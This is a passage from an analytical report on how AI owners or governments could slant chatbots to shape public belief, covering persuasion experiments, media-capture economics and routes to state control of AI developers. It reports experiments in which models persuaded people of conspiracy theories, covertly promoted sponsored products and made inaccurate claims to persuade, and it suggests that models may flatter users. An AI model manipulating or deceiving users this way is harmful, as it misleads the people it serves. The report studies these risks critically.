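An owner may also make the model less accurate. A broad instruction such as "be politically incorrect" affects subjects the owner never considered, and a narrow one can make the model raise a subject where it doesn't belong, as when Grok kept bringing up South Africa. An owner can avoid both problems by changing only a few answers and testing them first, but will then influence fewer beliefs.

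These checks work less well against a slant that was in the training data from the start, because testers have no earlier version without it to compare against. Waight and colleagues found such a slant by comparing answers across languages, which someone who reads only Belarusian can't do. If a government sets the same rules for every chatbot in its territory, its citizens also can't check one against a rival with different rules, unless they can reach a foreign one.

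## How far a model's answers change what people believe

The fifth step of the argument is that a model's answers shape what people believe. Researchers usually test this by asking people for an opinion, having them talk to a model, and then asking again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something neutral, which shows how much opinions change on their own. Most of these experiments measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 10 points means average agreement rose by a tenth of the scale.

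### Size and tuning

If persuasion depended mainly on training compute, the owners of the most hardware would also have the most persuasive models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. They told 19 models to argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

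Larger models persuaded people somewhat better, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, across models whose compute differed more than 10,000-fold. The pattern was clearest among open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.3 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

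Tuning made a bigger difference than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. On the researchers' curve, a company would need roughly 160 times the compute to gain that much from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

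The researchers then trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which the researchers estimate took about 50 times as much compute to train.

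That result is less encouraging for small developers than it looks. A version of GPT-4o scored the replies, and writing 12 replies takes about 12 times as much inference as writing one. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to models that companies had already tuned well.

The easiest way to make the models more persuasive was to change their instructions. Models that the researchers told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models more information about the user added only 0.4 points. But they had at most a short statement of the person's views and nine personal details, so this doesn't test the kind of system Amodei describes, which has gathered information about its users for years.

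A company with ten times its rival's training compute would therefore gain about 1.6 points on top of 9. Fogelson and colleagues left open whether persuasiveness keeps rising with compute. In these experiments it did, but slowly enough that a rival could make up the difference with better post-training.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. They did this mostly with another AI model, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for plenty of facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

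Persuasion depended on the number of claims, true or false. Making false claims doesn't seem to have helped in itself, since telling one model to invent information produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. A model that has to keep supplying facts probably runs short of true ones that support its side.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, tuning and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. An owner who wanted to persuade people as strongly as possible would thus leave evidence that a fact-checker could notice, although the people in the conversation mostly couldn't. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied to them.

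### Compared with skilled people

Those later experiments compared AI with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people in Britain to discuss policies or a charity by text, without telling them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they picked the policies they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

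| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Any company that can run a good model at full speed therefore probably has most of this advantage, even if the model has no unusual insight into people.

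The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In one experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. These results suggest that much of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts far longer.

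### Promoting a false belief and correcting one

An owner's influence would be less worrying if true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a model to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o:

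| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Change when told to argue against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard safeguards, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the model promoted a theory about as well as it discredited one, but arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it.

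OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but telling the model to be accurate cut its effect when promoting the theory by about two-thirds. In roughly 15 per cent of conversations the model stopped arguing for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. This limits what a rule about accuracy can achieve. On a question such as whether a merger served the country, a slanted model could argue either side using only true facts.

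Corrections worked well in the first experiment. After the model had argued for a theory, it rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, and people's belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, and from the same system that had misled them. An owner who slanted a model on purpose wouldn't supply a correction, so someone else would have to. People might not look for one, because those who heard the case for the theory came away trusting AI more than before.

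A fourth experiment compared four newer models and had people write a social media post about the theory. When instructed to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, even with the models that had changed beliefs substantially. Limited sharing might slow the spread of a false belief, but it would also make the change in belief harder for others to see.

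GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a model that refuses to argue for certain conclusions. This protects the public when those conclusions are false conspiracy theories, but the same control would let an owner build a model that refuses to argue for breaking up the owner's company. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that even if both sides in a political campaign can use the best model, its supplier can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

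### Slant in ordinary help

Most users go to a model for help with an email, a search or a purchase, not to be persuaded, and they could get a slanted answer without being told it is slanted.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

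Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. Attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. That is about an eighth of the scale's range, similar to the effect of an open argument with a chatbot. Most participants didn't notice the bias.

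*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, though the study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they considered. Someone who honestly judges every suggestion may therefore still end up with a one-sided set of reasons.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,004 people with mock search results pages about disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the control group to roughly the 60th percentile. Effects on policy support were weaker, and clear only for summaries that stressed harms. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect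 on people who knew less about the topic.

The largest change was in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an ebook from a catalogue after secretly marking a fifth of its titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61 per cent did. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 41 per cent did, and only 15 per cent of people noticed any bias. Most people care far less about which book they choose than about their political opinions, so this result is stronger evidence that people rarely notice promotion than that they easily change their minds.

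### Which influence is acceptable

A model that explains a tax proposal clearly may change people's opinions and help them. So how far opinions move doesn't show whether anyone has done something wrong, and people who disagree about the proposal will also disagree about which change is an improvement.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by judging the process. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers ask for participants' opinions before and after. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as the poll does, the paper treats the model's influence as acceptable unless there is some reason to think otherwise.

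Researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, either about one of 12 policy topics or, in the control group, about travel. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, which is fairly good news about these models. About 44 per cent of people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The deliberative polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the conversations with models didn't. The researchers suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, though they haven't tested this.

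The standard lets opponents agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on the answer. But somebody still has to choose the reading material and the experts, and old polls go out of date. A good overall result could also hide a narrow slant. A model could match the polls on 64 proposals and push its owner's view on the one about regulating AI, and the average would barely change. Hewitt and colleagues say that differences that benefit the company behind a model would be especially concerning, so testers would need to examine those topics separately.

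### From one user to a population

The experiments measure effects on individual users. A rough estimate for a whole population needs two more quantities:

change in average opinion = share of people reached × effect per user × net slant

Net slant is the average lean of the models in use, weighted by each model's share of users. A model that always favours one side counts as 1, a balanced model as 0, and a model that always favours the other side as −1.

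Suppose 20 per cent of adults ask a model about an issue, which is close to the share who ask AI for advice in a given week. Suppose a slanted model moves each person's view by 5 points, about half the effect of a model that openly argues a case. Both figures are illustrative.

| Models in use | Net slant | Change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, leaning in favour | 1 | 1.0 |
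| Two equal models, both leaning in favour | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two equal models, one in favour and one balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two models leaning opposite ways, with 70 and 30 per cent of users | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two models leaning opposite ways, with 52 and 48 per cent of users | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The change almost vanishes when two nearly equal models lean opposite ways, even though each is as persuasive as before. Nothing offsets the slant of a single model, and adding a second company's model doesn't help if it leans the same way, which is a real possibility. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant difference overall in how the six models they studied changed opinions, and most of the models in the Washington Post's test leaned left more often than right.

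By these figures, replacing two opposed models with one has a larger effect than a tenfold lead in training compute. The replacement raises the change from almost nothing to 1.0 point. The compute lead would increase the effect per user by about a sixth, which raises the first row from 1.0 to roughly 1.2 points.

Beliefs can shift considerably even when the average change is close to zero. In the last row, about half the users move 5 points in one direction and about half move 5 points in the other, so the two companies' users end up 10 points further apart. If people also choose the assistant that already agrees with them, each side could become more convinced.

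About 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after ten months, which would reduce the first row to about 0.15 points. But people use chatbots repeatedly, so the effect may build up. Suppose a user has one such conversation a month and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect carries over each time. The effect would eventually reach 5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 points per user, and average opinion would change by about 1.7 points. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way, and people may tire of arguments they have already heard.

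A change of 1 or 2 points in average agreement doesn't mean that 1 or 2 per cent of voters changed sides. A change that small might decide a close referendum, but it wouldn't make a broadly unpopular policy popular.

### How well the experiments match ordinary life

Many of the participants were paid volunteers from online panels, who might answer politely or say what they think researchers want to hear. The follow-up results are evidence against this, since someone who was only being polite would have little reason to still give a different answer ten months later. The donations also cost people real money, though never more than £1. The experiments can't show the responses of people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online.

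Holding people's attention is a more serious difficulty. In the 2026 experiments a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that few people would spend that long on a political argument without being paid. They add that a message's reach can matter more for mass persuasion than its persuasiveness. This reduces the threat from a small group with a very persuasive model and no audience, but less so from a company whose assistant already has hundreds of millions of users. The writing and search experiments didn't depend on people wanting to argue about politics, although the researchers chose the topics and slanted every session.

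There is only weak evidence so far that people discount a source once they know it is biased. In the shopping experiment, 61 per cent of people chose a promoted book without a warning, and 56 per cent did with an advance warning and a clear "Sponsored" label, a difference that could be due to chance. In the writing experiments, neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes. A general warning may fail because it doesn't identify which claims to doubt. Corrections that rebutted particular claims did work in the conspiracy experiments.

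However, none of the participants could switch to a rival assistant, as a real user can after being misled once or twice. Experience may also offer some protection. Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, although those who trusted it more were easier to persuade in either direction.

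## Why the number of independent sources matters

The option to switch to a rival assistant protects people only if the rival is not under the same pressure. Economists have studied this problem in newspapers and television, where the evidence goes back decades. They call it capture when a government or owner induces an information source to suppress or slant what it reports.

### The price of silence

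*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models what it would cost a government to hide bad news without censorship. Several outlets hold proof that a politician is bad at the job or dishonest, and the government privately offers each one something to keep quiet, such as cash or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. If even one outlet publishes the proof, all the voters find out, so the government wastes its money unless it silences every outlet.

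The result depends on four quantities:

- *n* is the number of outlets.
- *a* is what an outlet would earn from the story if no one else published it.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is what it costs the government to give an owner a benefit worth 1. Laws against bribery raise it.
- *r* is what staying in power is worth to the government.

Capture pays if *r* is at least *n* × τ × *a*. (If the two sides are exactly equal, it could go either way.)

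The government must pay every outlet the full *a* for its silence, which is what an outlet would earn by publishing alone. Suppose there are three outlets and *a* is 10. If all three published, they would share the audience and earn about 3.3 each. But an outlet that expects the other two to stay quiet could earn 10 by publishing, so it will refuse anything less. If the government only had to replace the shared earnings, the total bill would be the same for three outlets or 300, and having more outlets would give no protection.

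If *r* = 50, τ = 1.5 and *a* = 10, each outlet costs the government 15. It can afford three for 45, but four would cost 60, more than power is worth to it.

| Situation, with *r* = 50 | *n* | τ | *a* | Cost of silence | Does capture pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Three outlets | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 45 | Yes |
| Four outlets | 4 | 1.5 | 10 | 60 | No |
| Four outlets, owners easier to reward | 4 | 1.2 | 10 | 48 | Yes |
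| Three outlets, owners harder to reward | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 | No |
| Three outlets, story worth more | 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 54 | No |

Besley and Prat expect τ, which measures how hard it is for a government to reward a media outlet, to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private companies with many shareholders. A government can more easily reward an owner that has other businesses. For example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, and a government could please it by restricting car imports from Asia or building roads.

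The number of outlets also depends on what it costs to start one. Suppose an outlet has an even chance of finding the proof, so that a sole publisher can expect to earn 5. If starting up costs 1, the market supports five honest outlets, and the government can't afford to pay them all. If it costs 2, the market supports only two, and the government gains by paying outlets to stay silent. A third outlet would then open, because each can expect a sole publisher's income for its silence. A simple count of outlets can therefore mislead, and also because the government only has to pay outlets that are able to find the story. If only three of ten newspapers employ investigators, it needs to pay only those three.

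### Peru's bribes

Few governments leave records of what they pay for silence, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, demanded receipts and filmed many of his meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records, along with testimony and journalists' reports, to list the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to win Fujimori a third term.

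| Check on the government | Whom Montesinos needed | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Enough members for a majority | Under $300,000 |
| Courts | Enough judges, such as three of five in the Supreme Court | About $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |
| Television | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could usually turn to someone else if one asked for too much. He had no such choice with television because, as in Besley and Prat's model, a single channel could ruin the scheme however many others he had bribed. He paid the largest channel $1.5 million a month.

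These prices fit the model but don't prove it. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed them, although many of their channels were deeply in debt. McMillan and Zoido also think Montesinos paid television owners more because more was at stake. About 95 per cent of households in Lima had a television, and he believed what ordinary people saw on it could bring the government down.

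Montesinos worried much less about outlets with small audiences. He dismissed one serious newspaper because it printed only 80,000 copies, and he left alone Channel N, a cable channel with tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly broadcast a stolen tape of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change parties. Activists showed the channel on large screens in the street, the channels he had bribed began to broadcast the tape too, and the government collapsed. Exposure doesn't always have this effect. Peru's economy was already weak, and the recent election had been blatantly rigged. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma survived the release of tapes in which he told officials to harass his opponents.

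A government that controls the courts can also take over a channel without paying for it. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Peru's second-largest channel, said he had turned down $19 million for control of its news. After the channel investigated Montesinos, the government cancelled Ivcher's citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to other shareholders. The government faced demonstrations in Lima and condemnation abroad as a result. But four or even ten channels would be poor protection if a government could do the same to each of them.

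### One independent channel in Russia

Channel N was a single case, and its broadcast came at an unusual moment. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) measured the effect of one independent source across a whole country. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. Which places received it was largely a matter of chance once the researchers had accounted for measurable differences between areas, so they could compare votes in places with and without the channel.

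The channel reduced the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. These effects are large for one channel, and they help explain why a government might pay so much to silence the last independent channel.

We can't tell from this result how much a second or a fifth independent channel would add. The result also measures votes, which can change because people learn something true or because a channel favours one side. A channel that is independent of the government can still favour the side its owner prefers.

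### State and private owners

Supporters of public ownership have a respectable case for a state-owned source. Information is expensive to gather and cheap to pass on, so a private market may supply too little of it, and private outlets may serve the rich. The BBC's early managers defended their publicly funded monopoly on British broadcasting with similar arguments. Opponents expect a state-owned outlet to protect whoever is in office.

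In *Who Owns the Media?*, Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues (2003) tested these views in 97 countries. They traced the owners of each country's five largest daily newspapers and five largest television stations at the end of 1999, following chains of shareholdings until they reached a family, a state or some other final owner. On average, states controlled about 29 per cent of the newspapers and 60 per cent of the television stations. The state had a monopoly of daily newspapers, defined as more than three-quarters of the market, in 21 countries and a monopoly of television in 43.

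Countries with more state ownership of the media tended to have less press freedom, weaker political rights and worse health, even after the researchers allowed for income, schooling, autocracy and the state's role in the wider economy. In an earlier version of the paper, Djankov and colleagues report that state ownership of newspapers did more harm to political and economic freedom than state ownership of television, and that the harm didn't seem to be limited to state monopolies.

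Besley and Prat found a similar pattern in 88 of these countries:

| Newspaper market | Leader's average years in office | Corruption (0 to 6, higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Low state ownership | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| High state ownership | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Low concentration | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| High concentration | 10.8 | 3.5 |

Concentrated markets, where five newspapers had more than 75 per cent of sales, looked almost as bad as state-owned ones. The model predicts this, since fewer outlets and a lower τ both make it cheaper to silence the press. But neither team claims to have shown causation. A dictator may take over the newspapers because he already has the power to do so, and his long stay in office may have little to do with what they print.

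The ownership figures also leave out much government control. Djankov and colleagues correctly list all of Peru's leading newspapers and television stations as private in 1999, when Montesinos was signing contracts with their owners. In Singapore, one company published the five largest daily newspapers. They count as private because the company's largest shareholder was a family, but by law the government had to approve anyone who held the shares with extra votes.

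### What protects a public broadcaster

State ownership covers very different arrangements. Djankov and colleagues classify the BBC as state-owned, along with the two largest television stations in Myanmar. A ministry ran one Myanmar station and the army ran the other. The state could control what they broadcast and could hire or remove their staff. The BBC gets money from a licence fee, and its charter contains several safeguards against government interference, but at the time of the study the prime minister in practice chose its board of governors.

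Besley and Prat treat the BBC as an exception to the rule that governments can easily influence state media. In their terms, a guarantee of independence raises τ by making it hard for ministers to choose the stories, remove an editor or cut the budget after an awkward report. With *r* = 50 and *a* = 10, a single broadcaster would be safe only with a τ above 5, meaning that giving it a benefit worth 1 would cost the government more than 5. Four ordinary outlets would need only a τ above 1.25, so a single source needs a much stronger guarantee to be safe.

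The 97-country comparison only hints at how well such guarantees work, because it puts protected and unprotected broadcasters in the same category. In Canada, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, the state owned none of the five largest newspapers, but state stations had between 17 and 71 per cent of the audience of the main television stations. Democracies often have state television but rarely have state newspapers, which may be why state television appeared less harmful than state newspapers.

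A guarantee in a broadcaster's charter is also vulnerable to a government that dislikes it, because the parliament that wrote the charter can usually rewrite it. If that broadcaster is the only source, nobody else can tell a large audience about the change.

### Counting AI developers

Besley and Prat wrote about newspapers and television, so applying their model to AI is an inference, not supported by data on AI. The natural starting point is to treat each developer as an outlet. Applications that rent the same model would then count together as one outlet, just as newspapers without investigators don't raise the price of hiding a scandal.

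Developers may also depend on the same supplier. Montesinos used a similar shared dependence in Peru, where two television channels owed one bank a total of about $13 million. He gained leverage over both channels through one deal, in which he persuaded the bank's managing director to refinance their debts and solved the director's tax problem in return.

Suppose four AI developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to hide something. The chance that all four give in is about 6 per cent. Now suppose they all rent chips from one cloud company, and there is a 30 per cent chance that pressure on this company forces all four to comply. The chance that all four are silent rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0625, or about 34 per cent. Two fully independent developers would both give in only 25 per cent of the time, so they would be harder to silence than four that share a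 supplier.

The effective number of sources is the number of fully separate sources that would be equally hard to silence. Here it is about 1.5. If *P* is the chance that all of them give in, the effective number is ln *P* / ln 0.5. (The percentages are invented.)

| Chance that pressure on the shared supplier silences everyone | Effective number with 4 developers | Effective number with 10 developers |
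|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 per cent | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 30 per cent | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 per cent | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Adding six developers helps very little if there is a real chance of pressure at a supplier they all share. If that chance is 10 per cent, no number of developers could raise the effective number of independent sources above about 3.3. A second supplier that could take over quickly would help more than a dozen new developers renting from the first.

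A shared supplier matters more the faster it can hurt a developer. Almost all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, but a developer that lost access to new chips could keep using its existing ones for years. A cloud company could cut off service much sooner. However, the leading developers don't currently all rent from the same cloud company. A cloud company that forced out developers would also lose their rent, so it might charge a government more for its help than the developers would have charged to stay silent.

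A licence is probably the most dangerous shared point of control, because one office can threaten every developer at once without paying any of them. Malaysia required newspapers to renew their licences each year. Djankov and colleagues report that editors of critical newspapers came under pressure to resign and that self-censorship became normal. If licences for AI models depended only on safety tests, and developers could appeal to an independent court, officials would have much less room to apply this kind of pressure.

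### Where chatbots differ from newspapers

In the model, the protection from having many independent sources depends on how much a source gains by publishing what the others hide. A newspaper that prints a scandal its rivals have hidden will sell more copies, because readers can see the headline. A chatbot answers in private, so users of other chatbots may never learn that theirs left something out. If honesty wins a developer no new users, the government only has to replace what the developer would lose by staying quiet. In the earlier example, that lowers the total payment to at most 15, however many developers there are. If users don't notice the omission, the government might have to pay almost nothing.

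In Besley and Prat's model, a report from one independent outlet informs every voter, but an independent assistant used by 5 per cent of the public mainly informs that 5 per cent. A government or owner might therefore gain a lot by capturing only the most popular assistant, which would be pointless in the model.

Journalists can restore some of the protection by publishing tests like the Washington Post's, which reveal a slant to people who use only one chatbot. The press and the models are therefore not substitutes for each other. Chatbots also get much of their news from journalists, so a government that took control of the newspapers would make the chatbots less reliable without contacting any AI company.

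Open-weight models make it harder to control what people accept as true, because no government could pay or threaten everyone who runs a copy at home. But a copy has no information about events after its training unless it can search for newer reports, so it is a better defence against rewriting the past than against hiding a recent scandal.

Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can hide news but can't invent it, and that any pressure comes from a government. A developer, however, can slant its own model without anyone paying it. More competitors can still help because their slants may cancel out, but Besley and Prat cite other research in which more outlets can increase bias, for instance because readers like to have their opinions confirmed. A large number of assistants would make it hard for anyone to hide a fact from the whole public, but people could still avoid assistants that tell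 them things they would rather not hear.

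## How a state could come to control the most capable models

Paying or threatening every AI developer would be an expensive way for a government to influence what models tell people. It might find it simpler to control the models directly, and it could do much of that without owning an AI company. There are at least six ways to go about it:

| Form of control | What the government can do | Is it a state monopoly? |
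|---|---|---|
| Outright ownership | Decide how to train a model, who may use it and what it refuses | Only if the government also bars everyone else |
| One project under contract | Set the project's goals and terms, while company staff build the model | Only if nobody else may build at that level |
| Exclusive use of large compute | Keep others from training frontier models | Nearly, until others catch up with less hardware |
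| Licensing with a veto | Block or delay a release | No |
| Equity stake | Share the profits, and vote if the shares carry votes | No |
| Dependence on procurement | Stop buying unless the company changes its product or terms | No |

Only the first two let officials direct post-training. An official with a veto can't write a model's answers but can withhold approval until the company changes them. A shareholder or customer can ask for the same change, and the company can say no if it can afford to.

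A government with exclusive use of large amounts of compute would have close to a monopoly without a takeover, but it might not last, because rivals with far less hardware could still reach the project's present level through better methods. To prevent this, the government would also have to keep new methods secret.

### Legal routes in the United States

A US president can't simply seize an AI company. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The government would therefore probably need a new law or a willing seller to own an AI company outright, but it could gain other forms of control through existing laws.

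The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the US government the broadest powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the act could lead to a single government project. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and can control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities needed for this work. The government could place a contract with one developer and then allocate the cloud companies' chips to it. Other developers could still legally train frontier models but would lack the chips to do so.

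Concentrated hardware makes this route easier, because officials would need to send orders to only a handful of firms. But Hastings-Woodhouse writes that experts dispute whether it would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Cloud companies would also have a strong reason to sue, because they would lose many of their AI customers.

Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export, so the department can restrict access for foreign nationals in an American office as well as for customers abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency, so a company that wants to challenge one has mainly constitutional arguments.

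Two other laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. They cover only what the government and its contractors use for government work, so they can't stop a company from selling a model to the public.

Congress could also pass a secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That act gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Private companies could own reactors only after Congress changed the law in 1954, and then only with a licence. A similar law for AI could make it a crime to publish training methods or model parameters, two of the main things that help followers catch up.

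Secrecy would be harder to impose on AI than on the atomic bomb, which began as a government secret, because thousands of researchers already know how to train a language model. Even with nuclear weapons, the law could not always keep information secret. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

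### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

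On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first when a company already sells the product. It is less clear that officials can use it to demand a product on terms the company has never offered, and Hegseth did not test this.

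Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day.

Hegseth's ban could have harmed Anthropic far more than the loss of government customers. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power. A government could shut down a developer by threatening its suppliers, without taking over the company or changing its model.

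Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Competition between developers protects people much better against censorship than against a government's own use of AI, because a government has to silence every outlet that knows about a scandal to hide it, but needs only one willing developer to get the AI it wants.

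### Two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

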